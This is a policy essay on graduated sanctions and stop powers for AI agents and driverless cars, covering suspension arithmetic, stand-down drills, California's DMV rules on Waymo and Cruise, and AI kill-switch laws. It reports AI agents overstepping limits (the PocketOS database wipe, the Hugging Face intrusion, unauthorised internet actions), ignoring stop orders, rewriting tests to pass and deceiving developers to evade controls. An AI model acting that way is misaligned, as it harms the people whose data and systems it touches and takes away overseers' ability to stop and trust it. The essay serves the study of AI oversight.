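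Ayres and Braithwaite argue for the pyramid on the grounds that managers have different reasons for obeying the law. Some obey only when it pays, and they will exploit a regulator that never punishes. Many others obey because it is the law, and a regulator that treats them as crooks destroys their goodwill and encourages the industry to share methods of resistance. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend "tit-for-tat", a strategy from game theory. The regulator cooperates until the firm cheats, then punishes it, and forgives it once it complies again.

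The regulator also needs penalties of many sizes. If its only power is to take a television station off the air, it can rarely use that power, and the station knows this. An online marketplace that can only ban sellers for life has the same problem. But the top of the pyramid has to be severe, because the threat of escalation makes persuasion work at the bottom. A survey of 96 Australian agencies found a group, including the country's central bank, that had enormous powers and almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call them "benign big guns", though they concede that the data can't show whether these agencies achieved more than others.

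The pyramid suits operators better than agents, because a company can see the next penalty coming and change its behaviour to avoid it. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that some offenders don't respond to incentives, and that the law then has to take away their ability to offend. This could be the normal case for software that may have no memory of its last penalty.

### Penalties for agents that forget

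*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets out rules for AI agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base. Agents propose entries, then review and vote on each other's proposals. Violations lead to warnings, then limits on how often the agent may act, then loss of privileges and finally a ban. Serious violations, such as coordinated manipulation, count for more than a bad entry.

Each step deters agents that remember their penalties and operators who pay attention. For the rest, it works as containment, because the system enforces a posting rate limit even on an agent that has forgotten it. Agents and operators can look up their current status at any time, so forgetting is no excuse. At the higher levels, the system notifies the operator, who can pause and repair the agent.

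Johnson treats broken agents differently from hostile ones. Random errors, such as duplicate submissions or votes with no pattern, suggest a bug, while consistent bias related to the quality of the entries suggests manipulation. A broken agent goes into quarantine, which here is milder than full isolation. Its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but the episode doesn't count towards a ban. If nobody repairs the agent before the quarantine expires, the ordinary sanctions apply.

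The time limit is the best part of this design. Without it, a permanently faulty agent would keep using up reviewers' time, and an honest operator might never learn how to get its agent released. The limit also reduces abuse. Because an operator can start a quarantine by reporting that its agent is faulty, a cheat could do so to avoid punishment, but only until the quarantine expired.

It is unknown whether the sanctions work. Johnson simulated 100 agents over 500 rounds, with 30 runs in each of two scenarios, and no agent accumulated enough violations to receive even the first formal sanction. Removing the sanctions from the simulation changed nothing. Johnson suggests that the reputation system may have dealt with bad agents first by reducing the weight of their votes, or that the thresholds for sanctions may have been too lenient.

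### Whether to suspend before a review

Suppose a monitor flags a refund agent that may be paying a fraudster $600 a minute. An employee can review the alert in 20 minutes. If the company suspends the agent and the alert is false, delaying genuine refunds will cost the company $2,000.

Let q be the chance that the alert is real, h the harm per minute, t the number of minutes until review, and w the cost of a wrongful stop. Suspending the agent at once saves ht if the alert is real and costs w if it is false, so it is better than waiting when

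qht > (1 − q)w

For the monitor described earlier, q is only 8.7% because real violations are so rare that false alarms outnumber them. On average, suspension would prevent $1,042 of harm and cost $1,826 in wrongful stops, so the company should not suspend the agent on this alert alone.

It shouldn't ignore the alert either. Suppose throttling the agent would prevent 90% of the harm and cost $100 if the alert were false. The table compares the two responses after one alert and after a second alert from an independent monitor of the same quality, which raises q to about 90%.

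| Evidence | Response | Harm prevented | Cost of mistakes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alert | Suspend | $1,042 | $1,826 | −$784 |
| One alert | Throttle | $938 | $91 | $847 |
| Two alerts | Suspend | $10,804 | $199 | $10,605 |
| Two alerts | Throttle | $9,724 | $10 | $9,714 |

Throttling is best after one alert and suspension after two. More generally, with these costs, the company should do nothing if q is below about 0.9%, throttle the agent if q is between 0.9% and 61%, and suspend it above that. This supports graduated responses even if nobody cares about fairness to the agent, because mild measures do little harm when used by mistake and so are worth using on weak evidence.

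The choice also depends on how long review takes. If the single alert arrived at night, nobody could review it for eight hours, and a wrongful stop still cost $2,000, suspension would be better than throttling. But a wrongful stop usually costs more the longer it lasts. If every cost grew in proportion to time, the delay would not affect the choice.

The hard part is estimating h and w. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports a survey of IT leaders by WanAware, which sells monitoring software. In the survey, 90% were confident they could find rogue agents, but only 26% believed they could determine the agents' effects within minutes. Companies can easily underestimate the damage from a wrongful stop because other work may depend on the agent. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that suddenly losing a model could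 disrupt a company's workflows overnight. A company should therefore estimate h and w for each agent before deploying it, when nobody is in a hurry.

### When to skip steps

Gradual escalation is useless against harm that is over in seconds, because nobody can issue or read a warning in that time. In *Containing AI agents of chaos*, Vallas describes how an agent at a company called PocketOS found a credential with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to wipe the customer database and its backups in nine seconds.

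For a sudden loss like this, the decision rule should use the total harm instead of ht. Losing every customer record might cost $1 million, so even a 1% chance that the alert was real would justify risking a $2,000 wrongful stop. But the stop has to come before the deletion, so a program has to make the decision. *AGENTSAFE* suggests setting targets for this, for example halting unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time, but the paper doesn't show that any system meets that target.

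*Think Before You Act* (2026) lists three cases in which an agent should stop and refer a decision to a person without first trying to correct its own plan:

- A rule prohibits the action outright.
- Nobody could undo the action.
- The agent is genuinely unsure whether the rules allow it.

These are good tests, but a runtime gate should apply the first two, because the PocketOS agent thought it was fixing a problem.

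Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to be able to halt agents immediately, if necessary by cutting their access to the network and the model. Vallas, of the security company Goldilock Secure, wants monitoring software to automatically trigger an "air gap on demand", a rapid disconnection from critical systems. False alarms would also trigger the disconnection, so it makes most sense for a short list of irreversible actions, such as deleting backups.

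Escalation can also happen too slowly. SANS's *SEC536*, a security course description, cites a real intrusion in which an AI agent attacked a company for four days. The defenders later said, "There were alerts. They did not rise to the right level." OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake before the Hugging Face intrusion. One remedy is to put a deadline on every alert. An alert that nobody reviews in time goes to someone more senior, and the agent stays throttled until that person responds.

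### How offenders exploit mild first steps

If the first response to a violation is always a warning, the expected penalty for the first violation is zero however good the monitoring is, even if the violation is a campaign of fake reviews that earns $10,000. Tit-for-tat has the same weakness. Ayres and Braithwaite note that a firm that always cheats can exploit it only once, because the regulator punishes the firm from then on. But an operator that can open new accounts can exploit it once per account, and one with twenty copies of its agent could receive twenty first warnings.

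Violations by any of an operator's agents should therefore count toward a single record for that operator. The first response should depend on how serious the violation is. A $510 order might deserve a warning, but even a first fake review campaign should cost the operator at least what the campaign earned.

Agents could also exploit warnings that expire. If warnings lapse after 30 days, an agent could break a rule every 31 days and never face more than a warning. Keeping repeated violations of the same kind on record for longer would prevent this, while still letting an honest operator's isolated mistake expire.

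Operators can also stall. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss research by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a firm may gain by negotiating with a regulator even when complying would cost less than the penalty, because delay postpones its costs and may win concessions. They propose increasing penalties and inspections while the firm holds out. For an agent, the simplest version is to keep it throttled until its operator has fixed the problem, which gives the operator a reason to act quickly.

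### Stand-down drills

Suspending an agent works only if the agent really stops. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a test for this, called a stand-down drill. The organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has ceased all activity and can no longer access any systems.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, an opinion piece for network operators, explains how to run one:

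1. An authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes to make, including a message waiting to go to a supplier and an account update in a queue.
2. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission.
3. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded it all.

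The independent check matters most. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose main screen confirms a stop while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service. A drill should therefore trace every action under way when the stop order is given and record when the last one ends. It should also include runs in which the agent ignores the order, as several models did in Munirathinam's tests.

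Organisations need to test agents together as well as one at a time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Homeland Security News Wire. In a team drill, the organisation could cut off one agent and see whether the others finish its task or share their credentials with it, then try to stop the whole team at once.

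During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and, within an hour, ended the runs and isolated the machines, according to Eurasia Review. That is quick for a human team, but an hour is 400 times as long as the PocketOS agent needed.

If an agent stops properly in 20 out of 20 drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Demonstrating the 99.9% reliability in *AGENTSAFE*'s example would take about 3,000 drills without a failure. A company could automate 3,000 drills for a purchasing agent in a simulated shop and repeat them whenever it changed the model or added a tool. A taxi operator would need a test track for at least some of its drills, and would have to check both whether and where each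 car stopped.

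## How California enforces traffic rules on driverless cars

California can now respond to a driverless taxi's traffic violations with anything from a written notice to the loss of the company's permit. Until recently, police there could not ticket these cars. In September 2025, officers looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. The Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025) explains that authorities interpreted state law as allowing traffic tickets only for human drivers, so the officers told Waymo about the "glitch" instead.

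The state legislature had already passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024 to close this gap. The original bill would have let police ticket driverless cars, but lawmakers weakened it late in the process. Under the final version, police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which grants the permits that driverless cars need, adopted detailed rules in April 2026, and officers could start issuing notices on 1 July.

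### A notice is not a ticket

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the procedure for cars in commercial service:

1. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law fills in a notice. It records the alleged violation, the date, time and place, the number plate, and confirmation that the car was driving itself.
2. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to the company and the DMV within 72 hours.
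3. The company forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. The limit is 24 hours if the officer asked for priority review because the driving looked dangerous.
4. The DMV can demand more evidence, such as video, sensor data and a record of the car's braking and steering commands.

The DMV then decides what the company has to fix, if anything, a spokesman told the Miami Herald.

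The rules attach no fine to a notice. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, found "no specified penalties" for one. Some news reports missed this, including KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The mistake is understandable, because the DMV's own announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), said that police could now "cite" companies for moving violations. No set number of notices triggers a restriction on a company, although a human driver who collects enough tickets loses their licence. Under Public.law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company can contest it.

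After a traffic stop, the company accused of the violation delivers the notice to the DMV itself. According to the Assembly's paper, police don't have to send the DMV a copy and have no clear way to check that the company sent the notice. Officers must already send a copy when there was no stop, so the DMV could easily require one every time.

Neither the number of notices police have issued since July nor the DMV's response to them appears to be public. Until the DMV publishes both, outsiders can't tell whether the notices lead companies to fix anything.

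### Emergency calls and geofences

San Francisco's emergency services had complained for years about driverless cars blocking their way. The worst case came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out many of the city's traffic signals. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one of those calls.

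Since July, companies have had to staff an emergency line and answer calls within 30 seconds. Staff must know what the car is doing and be able to immobilise it, move it or let an emergency official move it. Police, firefighters and dispatchers can also send an emergency geofencing message, which orders driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. A company that breaks such an order can have its permit restricted or suspended.

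California's rule gives a company two minutes to instruct its fleet to clear an area, but sets no time by which the last car must be out. Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026) incorrectly says that the cars themselves must clear the area within two minutes. A strict deadline could be dangerous if a car had to push through a crowd to meet it, but a fire crew still needs to know when the street will be clear.

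The company also has 30 business days to give an official the information needed to start sending these messages, so a city that first asks during an emergency may not get it in time.

A geofence works only on a car that can still drive. Three days after the new duties took effect, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for the Fourth of July fireworks. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that several driverless cars stalled in traffic lanes, despite a planned geofence. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic, and removing some of the cars took three to four hours. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, has since asked the state to require companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes, share live data with the city and prove in tests that their cars can handle large events.

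### From restriction to revocation

Before the April 2026 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It now has several intermediate options.

| Response | Grounds | When it takes effect | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | A notice, a credible report or another incident | The company must answer within a reasonable time, or faster if the hazard may be imminent | Answer, because silence can cost it the permit |
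| Restriction on fleet size, area, road type, weather or hours, or a requirement for a human on board | A problem that doesn't call for full suspension | Usually after 30 days' notice | Submit data showing that it has fixed the problem |
| Suspension or revocation | A breach of the rules or an unreasonable risk of injury | Usually after 30 days' notice | Get a hearing first, if it asks within ten days |
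| Immediate restriction, suspension or revocation | An imminent hazard, for example. Misrepresenting safety information also justifies suspension | At once | Get a hearing within 21 days of asking, while the order stays in force |

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. This is a legal version of the choice between suspending an agent immediately and waiting for a review. The definition counts only the harm from waiting, so the DMV has to consider the harm from stopping a fleet by mistake when it decides how much to restrict operations.

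### What happened to Cruise

The DMV's experience with Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows why it needed measures milder than a complete shutdown. In August 2023, days after another state agency let Cruise expand its commercial service to all hours, the company's cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to shut Cruise down completely but had no power to order a smaller fleet, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut.

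On 2 October, a human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the company.

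Cruise went from a voluntary agreement to losing its driverless service in about two months, without any of the middle steps of an enforcement pyramid. The new rules add those steps, but they might not have changed the outcome. A regulator that depends on a company's own video can't safely supervise a company that hides part of it, so if the claims about Cruise were true, an immediate suspension would have been reasonable under either set of rules.

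By June 2026, the DMV had acted against only one other company, Pony.ai. In October 2021, a rounding error in the software of one of Pony.ai's test cars shut down the driving system, and the car hit a road divider and a sign. The DMV withdrew the company's permit and restored it in late 2022 on the condition that a safety driver be present. Under the current rules, the DMV could have imposed that condition straight away.

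### The order barring Waymo from freeways

Waymo began freeway rides in 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a repost of a news report. Waymo paused its freeway rides and in June recalled 3,871 cars for a software update, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. It began returning to freeways in late July.

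The problem came back about 14 weeks later. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and officers had to block it with their vehicles. According to Freedom Bunker, the highway patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident. A 30-second emergency line is little help to an officer who is driving a patrol car to block a taxi.

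On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from running cars without a human driver on any freeway in the state. The order became public on 17 November. The DMV said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering work zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It also said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to fix the problem. It is unclear whether any notice of noncompliance contributed to the order.

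The words "imminent hazard" point to the DMV's power to restrict a permit immediately. The rules for commercial service grant this power in two places. One refers to hazards from "testing", which looks like a drafting error, and the other refers to hazards from "deployment". The deployment provision seems to be the safer legal basis for stopping paid rides.

Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. That is relevant, but the legal test concerns the likelihood of severe injury, and work zones are full of people on foot. Even with firm braking, a car at 105 km/h needs about 85 metres to stop, nearly four times as far as at 50 km/h. The same fault returned after a recall, which makes the DMV's case much stronger. The Interstate 280 incident alone would have been weaker evidence because it involved one car and one unusual manoeuvre by the police.

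The ban has no end date. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that to return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Until then, it can carry passengers on surface streets and test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. Waymo has also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. The ban was still in force when Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) covered it around 20 November.

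The DMV must lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has addressed the problem, but the rules don't specify how many miles or tests are enough. A few weeks without an incident should not count for much, given how the last fix turned out. As with stand-down drills, even a perfect record is weak evidence if it is short. After 300 varied work zones without a mistake, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

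### Are the consequences too weak?

The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, thinks the notices are far too lenient. Its western vice president, Peter Finn, said that ordinary Californians would love to get "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket" when they made a mistake. The union has an interest in keeping human drivers employed, but it is right that California treats them differently from driverless cars. Arizona and Texas let police cite a driverless car's registered owner when there is no driver to cite.

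Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that fines of a few hundred dollars would matter much to a large technology company. Speedway Media reports that he sees more value in a record of violations that lets the DMV act on patterns.

Waymo's parking record supports him. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that its cars received 4,178 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, with fines totaling nearly $1 million. Some of the increase presumably reflects more driving, but the fines haven't stopped the violations. It is still hard to justify fining Waymo for bad parking but not for running a red light.

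A fleet-wide order works better than a ticket for cars that share software, because a ticket is meant to change one driver's behaviour. When three Waymos enter the same closed road, the cause is probably a single fault, but fining each car treats it as three separate offences. The freeway order applies to every car that might share the fault, and Waymo has a strong reason to fix it because the company can't resume freeway service until it does.

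But an order can stop a fleet that is safer than the drivers who would replace it. Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human-driven vehicles. Its reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025 as it put more cars on the road. However, the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that more than 80% of the 186 crashes reported by early October 2026 caused no apparent injuries, and that the Waymo was stopped in 82 of them. The crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

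Experts caution that these data come from limited operating conditions. The data are a good argument against taking Waymo off the road altogether, which the DMV did not do. They provide much less evidence about freeway work zones, because Waymo had offered freeway rides for only about a year, with a long interruption. A serious fault that appears only in a rare situation can easily go unnoticed in an average over millions of ordinary miles.

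The DMV could make the notices more useful by automatically opening an investigation when a company receives a certain number for the same fault. It would have to adjust that number for distance driven, because otherwise a careful company with 1,000 cars could face an investigation long before a reckless one with ten. Crash totals also depend on how much a company drives. Waymo's cars account for 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line, but Waymo also runs by far the largest driverless taxi service.

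## Who may order a stop and when operation may resume

California's DMV could bar Waymo from the state's freeways because driverless cars need a DMV permit to operate. Software agents need no such permit, and no American law written for AI lets an official halt one that is already running. When the US government wanted to restrict two AI models in June 2026, it used export controls.

According to Perez, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

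The government cited a demonstrated bypass of Fable's safeguards, but it disclosed no specific national security finding and did not publish the order. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

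Perez argues that any law on stopping AI has to settle four questions: what someone can stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. In June, only the first had a clear answer, because Anthropic could cut off access. Anthropic and the government disagreed about the other three.

### What an order can stop

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Perez counted any binding rule that lets a public authority order a halt, requires a company to carry one out, or requires developers to build in the ability to halt.

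"Seven of forty" slightly exaggerates the gap. The forty include 13 state laws on companion chatbots, and counting those as one would make it seven of 28. Nine of the others are technical standards or company policies, most of which aren't binding. The survey also leaves out laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so it doesn't count the DMV's power over Waymo.

But only three of the seven, the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law, provide a way to stop a system in operation. The Chinese measures let regulators suspend a service, mainly to control information. California's act is about labelling. If a customer modifies a system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the company that licensed it must revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for every other customer.

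None of the forty covers the servers, chips or electricity that an agent depends on, or provides for stopping it at several points at once. This is a serious gap because an agent that loses its model can often switch to another company's.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say in their policies that they will delay or withhold development or release in some circumstances, but Perez found no commitment to halt a model already in use.

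### Who may give the order

The EU's AI Act divides the power to stop a system among several parties. Most of its stop provisions concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The Act calls the company that uses a system the "deployer" (roughly the operator) and the company that supplies it the "provider" (roughly the developer).

| Article | Who acts | When | What they can or must do |
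|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system | When they judge it necessary | Halt it with a stop button or similar procedure |
| 26(5) | The operator | It has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions | Suspend use, and tell the developer and the national authority |
| 79 | The national authority | A system breaks the rules and presents a risk | Order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most, then step in if the company fails to |
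| 80 | The national authority | A developer has wrongly classed a system as not high-risk | Order the developer to follow the high-risk rules |
| 81 | The European Commission | Someone objects to one country's measure | Decide whether it was justified. If so, every member state must act |
| 82 | The national authority | A high-risk system follows the rules but still presents a risk | Order the company to remove the risk |
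| 83 | The national authority | Required documents or markings are still missing | Restrict, ban or recall the system |
| 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | It considers this necessary | Require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it |

A developer that defies the Commission under Article 93 risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

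No public authority may use the stop button. An authority can still stop a running system indirectly by ordering a recall, which under the Act can include disabling the system's use. The procedure can take 15 working days, so it works much better for a biased hiring tool than for an agent that is deleting records.

The authorities' powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The stop function requirement and the operator's duty to suspend were due to start on the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028, so they may not apply yet. Even when they do, many agents will fall outside them. An office purchasing agent would not normally be high-risk, and driverless taxis mostly come under the EU's separate vehicle rules.

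Perez points out that the Act can also give the duty to act to the company less able to stop the system. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes the system's provider. The company that trained the model, and may still run it, must then give the new provider information and technical access, mainly so that the new provider can show that the system meets the rules.

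In Korea, the head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could request a shutdown that the company has no means of carrying out.

Under Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension or recall. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility in any of the national laws.

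### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It would cover a company that meets three conditions:

- It runs an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power, at US cloud prices.
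- It offers the system to others, for example as an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The revenue condition could exempt the newest models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. Read literally, the bill would not have covered Anthropic for that model until 2027 at the earliest. The secretary could correct this, because the bill requires the department to update its definitions every year.

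Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as throttling, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version could be especially useful to a hospital that relies on the model, because staff could keep working while the developer repaired the new one.

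The secretary could issue an emergency order after any of four kinds of incident:

- The system, or someone else, sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

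The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance, for instance by inspecting the site. This is useful because even a company acting in good faith can miss something, as OpenAI did when it overlooked a version of the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

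The bill sets fines of up to $2 million a day for violations, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine is $7.3 billion a year, so a company that makes much more than that in revenue from one model might find it cheaper to pay than to switch the model off. The bill also lets the attorney general take the company to court, which is probably a stronger threat than the fine.

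The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before new members take office on 3 January. He has some Republican support beyond Moran's. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie of Kentucky also wants AI developers to maintain a kill switch.

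### Rival proposals in Congress and California

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

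The main dispute is over state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. In November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a version that would let states keep stricter rules. Lieu also wants federal law to set only a minimum.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Perez notes that the requirement would have covered the model, its training and every derivative under the developer's control, and that developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

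In September 2026, Newsom returned to the idea with an executive order. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that the order asked officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, but did not itself require a kill switch. They recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, as the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced. They also proposed letting the state limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

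CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the shutdown power as a backup for when a company refuses to contain its own system. The recommendations have no legal force, and legislators can begin introducing bills on 7 December.

### How much evidence is enough

The AI Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to find that an incident has occurred before issuing an emergency order, which could be much too late. A refund agent losing $600 a minute would take almost four months to cause $100 million in damage, but an attack on a power grid might cause that much before anyone at the department had read the first report.

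The loss-of-control condition, by contrast, is too easy to meet, because it requires no harm. A coding agent that rewrites its tests to make them pass is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. Such behaviour is common enough that an official who wanted to act against a large AI company could probably find an example. The company's main protection would then be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

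The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only companies that offer the system to others. The Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would apply to a similar case. A lawyer could argue that the testing exclusion ends once agents attack someone else's computers, but the bill still wouldn't apply if the model was unavailable to customers. This gap is strange, given that the sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

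California's proposal would allow earlier action. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

The longer a stop will last, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Suppose halting a model costs $50 million a day, and the suspected danger, if real, would cause $10 billion in harm. A mistaken five-day halt costs $250 million. By the same rule as for suspending the refund agent before a review, the halt is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds about 2.4%. A mistaken 90-day halt costs $4.5 billion, so the chance has to exceed about 31%. Officials can therefore justify a short halt on evidence too weak for a long one, as long as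 they have to produce better evidence to renew it.

### Whose knowledge counts

The developer usually knows more about a system than the official or operator who may have to stop it. Under the EU's AI Act, an operator must suspend a high-risk system if the operator has reason to think that using it as instructed may be dangerous. But the developer writes those instructions, and the operator can't inspect the model. A bank might notice that its lending system has started rejecting an unusual number of applicants but be unable to tell whether the model is at fault.

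Outsiders have even less power. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act may complain to the national authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. A panel of independent scientists can warn the EU's AI Office about a general-purpose model, but it can't force the developer to grant access or the AI Office to act.

Perez proposes three changes that would give operators more influence. Developers would share their test records with operators. Operators would report serious incidents to the authority and the developer at the same time, instead of telling the developer first. If an operator presented credible evidence, the authority would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. These changes seem modest for their benefit, because the Act already requires developers to compile the records and operators to monitor their systems.

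California already requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Reportable incidents include some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Developers must inform an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But neither law specifies what the recipient should do next or empowers it to interrupt the model. The California recommendations would shorten the ordinary reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. This would help only if somebody had the expertise and power to respond.

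Independent auditors could provide evidence that doesn't come from the developer, but they may depend on the developer for work. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The state's experts suggest that officials consider assigning auditors to developers. The experts also want to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

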